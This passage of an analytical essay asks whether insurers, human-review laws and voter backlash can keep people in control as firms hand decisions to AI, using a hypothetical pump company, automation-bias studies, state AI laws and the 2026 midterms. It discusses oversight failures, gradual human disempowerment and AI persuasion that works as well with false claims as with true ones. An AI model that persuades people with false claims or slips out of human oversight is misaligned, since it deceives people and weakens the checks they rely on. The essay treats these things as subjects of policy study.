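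The insurers that do sell AI cover come closer to what the sceptic needs. Some test a system in simulations before they set a price, which amounts to an outside audit. Brokers and insurers say guardrails could also become a condition of cover. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the insurer Cowbell plans to sell small American businesses a policy from January 2027 that covers losses when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without required approval. The policy assumes that some actions need approval, but it matters a great deal whether Cowbell will charge more to companies whose approvals are a formality.

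Human supervision is only one way for insurers to reduce claims. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million, plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). If this works, the pump company could get cheaper insurance by buying a second automated system to watch the first, without rehiring any buyers.

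## Whether rules can keep people in the decisions

An insurer may not care whether a person or another machine monitors the pump company's system, but a government can require that a person do it. A government can also act before anyone gets hurt, whereas a court usually has to wait for an injury. The sceptic's third premise is that such rules will keep people in charge. Some rules require that humans be able to oversee AI systems, some let people contest automated decisions, some forbid machines from deciding alone, and some make AI developers disclose their safety practices or submit to outside audits.

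### What the rules demand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, lending, education and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that their overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, reverse any decision and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border officials.

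Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, such decisions are lawful only with the person's express consent, when they are necessary for a contract, or when legislation authorises them. Someone who consented or signed a contract can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that a right to contest must involve more than having a human look at the case.

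Under California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire workers, and if they "primarily" rely on one, a human must corroborate the decision, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains. Many companies will have to comply. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* cites a survey in which 90 per cent of American managers said they had at least one tool that automates part of management.

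Illinois and New York regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both cover models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Their main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Of the two states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit.

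| Rule | Takes effect | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in some regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 947 | July 2027 | $500 per violation in suits by employees, plus possible punitive damages |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
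| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

Most of the decisions the pump company handed over fall outside all five. In Europe its hiring system would count as high-risk, and an applicant it rejected without human involvement could invoke Article 22. But no rule requires a person to choose the foundry, the product lines or the site of the next plant. The twelve buyers lost their jobs because the company closed their department, not because software scored them badly. Another new Californian law requires employers to announce mass layoffs due to automation under the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement", according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Twelve jobs would probably be too few to count. The Illinois and New York laws cover a model that evades its user's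 control, which the pump company's system has never done.

These rules protect individuals from unfair decisions and the public from disasters, but human influence over the economy could shrink a great deal even if every company obeyed them.

### A signature, a refusal or an understanding

Even where a rule applies, it may only require a person to sign off on the system's decision. In California the reviewer can corroborate a firing with the same data that the system used, so she may confirm only that the system processed that data correctly. In June 2026 the bill still required an "independent investigation", according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The final law gives the reviewer some power to refuse, because the employer cannot use an output that she finds inaccurate or cannot corroborate. But the law doesn't define "primarily relies",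 and an employee who thinks her employer only pretended to check cannot sue for lost wages, as National Law Review's *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions* points out.

The GDPR has a similar gap, since a company might escape Article 22 by having someone click "approve". European guidance tries to prevent this. Reviewers need the authority and capability to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, according to PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*. Judges have also been willing to examine how much the human contributed. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human reviewers had played little more than a symbolic part when its software cut off drivers accused of fraud. Later that year the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it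 heavily, even though the lender formally decides.

Article 14 requires that overseers have the power to refuse and understand the system well enough to notice when something is wrong. It doesn't require anyone to show that they do notice. The Illinois audit instead gives outside auditors access to unredacted documents and requires them to assess the developer's internal controls, so they should learn whether the developer follows its own safety plan. But they would learn little about what thousands of its customers let the model decide.

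### How people review machines

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies assign them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. An expert in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that people treat human oversight as a "panacea". Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it, which neither Article 14 nor the Californian law requires.

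Some evidence for Green's argument comes from offices where people review software's decisions every day. From 2014 Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, although this could mean that the software was nearly always right. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged. They did so over two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to read a medical file, according to the report's figures. Cigna disputed the account.

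In experiments, researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can measure its effect separately. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience read about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent. In a randomised trial in 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave ChatGPT's advice to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course in using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of six cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, and the rest scored 85 per cent. Article 14 roughly asks overseers to know about automation bias, but knowing about it does not seem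 to prevent it.

Reviewers are no better at spotting unfairness. In a study reported in 2025, the European Commission's research centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants. When the simulated AI strongly favoured one race, participants followed its preference up to 90 per cent of the time.

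A study of child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favourable to the sceptic. Call screeners there use a computerised risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A software fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, even when overriding the software required a supervisor's approval. The screeners had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they knew things that the score left out. Reviewers in California may lack this advantage if they check only the system's own data.

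### When review makes the results worse

A better AI system can make human review harder to justify. Suppose the system gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of these errors, but also overturns a share f of the good decisions. If all mistakes cost the same, she improves the results only when

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of its good decisions. If the system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, she removes 50 mistakes and adds 18. If it makes only 10, she removes 5 and adds about 20. She adds more mistakes than she removes once the system's error rate falls below about 4 per cent, even though she is no worse at her job. The managers in the hiring study, whose overrides led to worse hires, may have been in this position.

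Reviewers may also become less skilled. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to detect growths. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall.

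Programmers already supervise AI agents on long tasks, and they check fewer steps as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have replaced routine approval with more useful attention. In March 2026 Anthropic also reported that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Because people were approving almost everything, it was reasonable for Anthropic to introduce an AI classifier, but this removed users from many of those decisions.

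Apart from accuracy, the reason for human review is that people who still practise a skill can take over from the AI, which the pump company's directors could not do. If accuracy were the only reason, Davidson would be right that keeping people in the decisions has little merit.

### Testing the people who watch

Airports have a partial remedy for inattentive reviewers. Security software occasionally inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. A regulator could similarly plant errors among an AI system's decisions, and require retraining or more staff when overseers missed too many. Article 14 is meant to keep overseers attentive, and these tests would measure whether they are. Testing would not guarantee good results, since undercover testers in 2015 got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70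 attempts.

Nuclear regulation also protects people's ability to take over. American reactors must have a minimum number of licensed operators on site, and each operator must pass a practical test every year, often on a control-room simulator. A law could require every pump maker to keep a small purchasing team, so that none could gain an advantage over domestic competitors by cutting it.

The comparison is weaker for the decisions that matter most to the pump company. An examiner knows how an operator should respond to a simulated loss of cooling water, but nobody could test directors by planting a subtly bad factory site in the board's papers, because it might take ten years to find out whether a site was a good choice. The United States also has fewer than a hundred commercial reactors, and it could hardly license staff in the same way at every company that uses AI.

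### Regulators who need AI to check AI

Inspectors may understand an AI system even less well than the company using it, but this need not make regulation ineffective. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves drugs without knowing exactly how they work, once manufacturers have shown in trials that the drugs are safe and effective. A regulator could similarly refuse to license an AI system until its maker had tested it on real tasks, and could compare the results with those of people doing the same work.

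But a drug keeps the same formula after approval, while a developer may update a model several times a year. A trial would also miss harm that appears only when thousands of companies use similar systems. The pump company would pass easily, and its good results would not show that an industry was losing the people who knew how to run it.

The FDA's own staff have begun to rely on AI. In June 2025 the agency introduced Elsa, an assistant that can summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. The following month, CNN reported that some employees said Elsa had invented studies, so they had to check its answers. A regulator that uses AI to keep up with AI still needs its own staff to review the output, and they will be just as busy as Cigna's doctors.

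### Companies that help to write their own rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator that the rules come to serve the industry. New York's RAISE Act became much weaker between its passage in 2025 and its final form in 2026. The original would have banned developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The final text has no such ban. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that amendments also cut the maximum penalties, from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. For the smallest developer covered, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue.

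California's law also became narrower. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader bill that covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and the 2026 law leaves out all three. A coalition of business groups had opposed including contractors, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*.

Industry influence does not always weaken a law. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments clarified who could carry out an audit and what it should include after concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, an organisation called Secure AI and the state's own emergency agency. The result is still stricter than the laws in New York and California. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard.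 That might mean the rules are sensible, or that they place very little burden on OpenAI.

Regulation can fail when the regulator depends on the company it regulates. The American aviation authority let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then tightened the authority's control over those employees. To protect auditors' independence, Illinois bars AI developers and their auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

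Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a better arrangement at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors often falsely reported that it met the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Illinois could assign and pay auditors this way fairly easily. Rechecking their work would be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could measure smoke from the same chimney again, because there may be no agreed way to measure the risk from an AI model.

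### Laws drafted by AI

Legislators can also delegate writing the rules to AI. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that AI would help draft and revise its laws, and expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer had told staff he wanted "good enough" rules.

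Legislators have never written most laws themselves, so AI drafting may change less than it seems to. A 2019 investigation by USA Today and its partners found that, over eight years, American state legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from texts supplied by companies and interest groups. A neutral AI system's draft might be better than a lobbyist's. But officials who no longer draft laws may lose the ability to judge a draft, much as the pump company lost the ability to buy castings. They would then depend on AI to write the rules meant to keep people in control of it.

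American agencies already follow a procedure that could limit this. They normally have to publish a proposed regulation, invite public comments and answer the important ones, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency's reasons are poor. But the procedure depends on comments taking some effort to write and on someone reading them. When the federal communications regulator consulted on internet rules in 2017, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments it received were fake, according to New York's attorney general. Real comments could also be a problem if AI systems write and answer them. The pump company's system could draft a well-argued objection to a proposed rule, and the agency's system could summarise it and draft a well-argued reply. An official would sign the final regulation, and a judge reviewing it would find the agency's reasons good.

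## Whether voters would force a correction

A judge can strike down a regulation only if the agency broke the law, but voters can remove the government that wanted it. The sceptic's fourth premise relies on this power, which could in principle repair all the other safeguards. A new legislature could tax the wealth that AI systems control, widen liability, or require every pump maker to keep human buyers.

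Democratic backlash is public opposition to AI that turns into organised pressure, votes and law. For it to return any control to people, they have to notice that they have lost something, blame AI, organise, win votes, and get a law passed and enforced. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed about one time in three. But voters can try again, and with three independent attempts the chance of at least one success would be about 70 per cent. That figure is too high if the attempts fail for the same reason. For example, if people never notice the loss, more elections will not help.

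### Why sceptics expect resistance

Jedlička faults scenarios in which humans lose control gradually for leaving out opposition. He writes that where Kulveit and his co-authors do consider a revolt, they assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. He expects people to mobilise, partly because the workers under threat today are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than workers harmed by earlier machines did. People also act on what they believe, so if the public blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, AI companies will face the anger anyway. People may even act before the harm arrives, and Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such anticipation is strong enough to redirect the technology.

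He also expects opponents of the backlash to organise. People who work for AI companies, supply them or otherwise depend on them could form a well-funded bloc of "AI-loyalists". He concedes that today's protests are too small to halt AI, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. The world could also follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

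A second argument for the sceptic, from an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, is that majorities already lack the control that AI is supposed to take from them. One participant argued that if most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to shut a data centre and stop running a particular model, they could not reliably force it to, because laws and procedures protect the company. Another replied that a supermajority could do it if it cared enough, because members of Congress would want to please so many voters, the president would probably agree with them, and "laws can do a lot". The first participant doubted that politicians would follow the public so closely when power is already so unequal.

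### What people notice

A supermajority of Americans seems to support the general principle that AI should stay under human control. In a poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published in October 2026, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure this. Sixty-four per cent also thought AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). A year earlier, 80 per cent had told Gallup that the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025).

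People agree much less about what to do. When Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 8 in 10 wanted a careful approach, but respondents split over who should oversee AI, with 28 per cent choosing the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. In a CBS and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). A politician could satisfy most of these people with a fairly weak law.

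Many people also expect AI to harm other people rather than themselves. In a Fox News survey of 1,005 registered voters in November 2025, 58 per cent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created within five years, and 10 per cent expected the opposite. Yet among those with jobs, 29 per cent were not at all concerned about losing their own to AI, and 12 per cent were extremely concerned. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October 2026, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. People who feel this way are unlikely to organise politically. They might still vote against AI companies, since voters often judge a government by the state of the country more than by their own finances.

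The same poll asked about something close to structural control transfer. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That is nearly as many as the 65 per cent who saw a high risk of many jobs being lost, and far more than the 33 per cent who saw a high risk of human extinction. So people recognise the danger when a pollster describes it, but it is harder to notice in their own lives. The pump company's directors, for example, could have told a pollster that the risk was high on the morning of the forty-minute meeting and then approved the system's plan.

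### Data centres and picket lines

Voters can organise more easily against a building, such as a data centre. Texas shows that an angry public can push a politician to change course, though his announcement may change little. Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026, after opposition had grown, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Public Citizen, an advocacy group, then found that the state was still issuing some, and that officials shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott had formal control over the permits throughout, but outsiders had to discover that his order was not working. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the order a pause "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction and defeated him in November.

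On the same day, voters in ten states chose new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives and that 77 per cent of voters rejected data centre development. A campaign group claims that the industry and its allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, spending clearly did not decide these votes.

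Most of the measures are modest. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that many apply only to centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or last for a limited period such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Existing data centres may even be able to charge higher rents because they will face fewer new competitors. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that Kansas voters adopted a stronger measure, a local ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse. But analysts cited in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expect tighter rules more than broad bans, and think projects may move to other states. Local voters have stopped or delayed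 some data centres and changed the terms for others, but there is no sign yet that they have reduced the use of AI.

Workers can sometimes set limits on AI and automation without winning a vote. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work. The contract did not keep AI out, since writers may still use it if the studio agrees. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their new contract kept a ban on fully automated equipment but lets ports introduce machines that people help to run.

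Both groups could win because their employers could not operate without them. The pump company's buyers could have gone on strike during the first year, when they still checked every order. Once the system was placing orders alone, a strike would have cost the company nothing.

### Looms, threshing machines and reactors

The Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811, did not stop or noticeably delay mechanization. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them, made machine-breaking punishable by death, and hanged 17 men after trials at York in 1813. Some employers raised wages for a while, but the number of power looms, which Luddites had attacked in Lancashire, grew from roughly 2,400 in 1813 to about 100,000 twenty years later.

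Farm labourers did better in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. They destroyed nearly 400 threshing machines, which took away their winter work. Courts sentenced 252 people to death, of whom 19 were hanged, and the government shipped nearly 500 to Australia. Jedlička describes the direct impact of both movements as often short-lived. Yet Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose *Captain Swing* (1969) he cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, so the riots did delay the technology. Farmers lost little by giving way, since labour was cheap and the machines saved them little. A company that competes through its AI would lose much more.

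Most of these rioters had no vote, but their protest may have affected elections. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament extended the vote the following year, though not to the labourers.

Voters have sometimes stopped a technology altogether. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. Germany got about 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000 and closed its last three reactors in 2023, after decades of protest.

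American protesters mainly made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Police arrested 1,414 people at the Seabrook site in New Hampshire in 1977. Its first reactor entered service in 1990, and the owners abandoned the second. Utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, in large part because of high interest rates, rising costs and weak demand for electricity. Protest helped to stop some reactors, but most of those already under construction opened. Nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11 per cent in 1980 to about 20 per cent in the 1990s.

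Nuclear power is a good precedent for data centres, which also need land, permits and a connection to the grid. It is a poor precedent for the pump company's software, because a reactor is easy to find and other power stations can replace it, while the pump company has lost the people who could replace its system.

### The midterms of November 2026

The American midterm elections were the first large test of whether opposition to AI wins votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives to the Republicans' 173, and will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Many of the winners had campaigned against data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won by 50 per cent to 45.

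It is harder to establish how much AI affected the results. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House. This was the lowest figure for any of the five issues in the poll, compared with 90 per cent for government corruption and 89 for the cost of living. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet predominantly voted for Republican candidates. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), an Ohio professor who had polled the state on data centres warned against too simple an explanation of the results.

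A Republican primary in Utah is cleaner evidence, because a national swing to the Democrats cannot explain the result. Stuart Adams, the longest-serving president of the state senate, had championed an AI campus of up to 9 gigawatts near the Great Salt Lake. In June he lost to a challenger from his own party by 43 per cent to 34. Two county commissioners who had supported the project also lost.

Groups with AI money spent heavily on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate proves little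 about the effect of its spending. Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million to support him.

That victory cost Leading the Future another $25 million, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give until many of the company's employees objected. These employees had the same kind of influence that the twelve buyers once had, and they would lose it if OpenAI no longer needed them. By the general election the industry had become cautious. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis in which only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Elon Musk spent far more than both networks. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp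 and Wendler, 2026) puts his spending on Texas Republicans at roughly $224 million, and the Republicans lost nearly every statewide race there.

The organised backlash also depends partly on money from an AI company. About half of the $80 million that Public First's political action committee had raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Even if Anthropic sincerely wants stricter rules, a movement that relied on its money would find it hard to demand a law that Anthropic opposed.

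### From votes to law

Winning an election is not enough to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need votes from at least four Republicans. If President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", vetoed a bill, they would need eleven Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House to override him. Some incoming committee leaders have reportedly lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

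A company that wants to avoid regulation only has to win at one of these stages, but the same obstacles have protected the rules that already exist. Large technology firms want Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, which means overriding them with a federal one. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years (Butler, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, 2025). The Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026). Later that year its supporters failed to attach pre-emption to a defence bill. The Senate vote is the best recent evidence for the supermajority argument, although it shows a supermajority blocking a law, which is much easier than writing one.

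Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He cannot override state law, but a lawsuit may persuade a state to back down. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version lacks many important safety and testing requirements.

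Congress may yet override state AI laws as part of a bargain that adds federal safeguards. A bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, but would also have required the largest developers to hire independent auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a similar freeze in a later bill because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Since the election, the Democrat Lori Trahan has been rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican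 co-author had not accepted the changes by the end of November.

### People who like AI, and AI that persuades

Jedlička's AI-loyalists would need support from outside the industry, and satisfied users might provide it. In a Gallup survey in 2025, 71 per cent of daily users of generative AI called it just another technology that people would learn to use, compared with 35 per cent of people who never used it, according to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025). If using AI makes people less worried, the backlash could shrink as AI spreads. But the gap may instead exist because people who were already relaxed about AI use it more. The Fox News survey of December 2025 suggests that use and worry can grow together. Nearly half of voters used AI at least monthly, up 6 points in six months, and 63 per cent were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points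 in two years.

Shareholders also gain from AI, but they are a weak voting bloc because the richest tenth of American households own most of the shares. Local governments may be more useful allies, since many people expect data centres to bring in tax revenue.

AI could also help its supporters change voters' minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat with an AI about something neutral did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters. When the debaters returned after about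 eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, it still moved ratings 4.1 points further than they did.

The AI was more persuasive than people because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, that number fell to about 12 and the AI lost its whole advantage. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

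Most of the effect on opinions faded. A median of ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to almost nothing. If a campaign got a tenth of all voters into such a conversation just before an election, average agreement would shift by about 1.3 points, or by about 0.2 if the conversations took place ten months earlier. This might decide a close race, but it would not have saved the data centres. The researchers also paid their participants, and few voters would argue with a stranger's software for 14 minutes without being paid.

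Opponents of AI could use the same tools, and Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion might help small campaigns compete with rich ones. But AI developers can decide which positions their models will argue for, so a movement against those companies might depend on them for its most effective campaign tool.

### What the backlash asks for

Most people who oppose data centres are not asking for human control over decisions. When researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, in an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities, while 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry (The Conversation, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026). A year earlier, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, 71 per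 cent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently and 61 per cent were concerned about its electricity use (Newsmax, *Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2025).

Some observers think voters who oppose data centres are objecting to something larger. One former official told Broadband Breakfast that voters resent the concentration of power in a few people's hands. If he is right, the backlash is closer to the question of control, but it is aimed at billionaires rather than AI systems. A law that broke up the largest AI companies might satisfy these voters and leave the pump company's system running as before.

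People can still protect human control without intending to. The dockworkers wanted to save their jobs, but their contract also keeps people at the ports who know how to run the cranes. If a law had forced the pump company to keep its buyers, the directors could have switched the system off and relied on them instead. So the remedy people accept matters a great deal. A government could instead give the buyers a generous income, and a developer could pay for its own power station and keep everybody's electricity bills down. Both would remove a real grievance and weaken the backlash, but the company would still have nobody who could buy castings.

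Politicians have started to separate the popular complaints about AI from the rest. When Trump asked for a federal law to override state AI rules, his order exempted state laws on child safety and data centres, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) notes. States could keep acting on two of the issues that anger voters most, while losing much of their power over how companies build and use AI. Limits on data centres might restrain the pump company a little by making computing more expensive, but even if they doubled its computing bill from $200,000 to $400,000 a year, the system would cost a fifth as much as the small purchasing team that could replace it.

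## Whether votes keep their force when the state no longer needs people's work

Voters could still elect a government that regulated the pump company's system directly, and the sceptic relies on this. But governments may respect the formal right to vote largely because they need voters to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. If AI did the work, generated the revenue and defended the state, elections could continue while governments lost much of their reason to act on the results.

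Duvenaud told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said democracy spread through competition between countries rather than moral enlightenment, because countries that educated their people and gave them political power got better armies and more productive economies.

### What a state gets from its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) discusses taxes, security forces and the legal system. The pump company illustrates the tax argument. Suppose its twelve buyers earned $1.2 million a year between them and paid $300,000 of that in tax. The system that replaced them costs $200,000 a year to run, so the company makes $1 million more profit and pays 21 per cent of it, or $210,000, in American corporation tax. A rate of 30 per cent on that profit would replace all the lost revenue. But the government would get the money from one company instead of twelve voters,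 and it would have less reason to pay for the schools that trained people like them.

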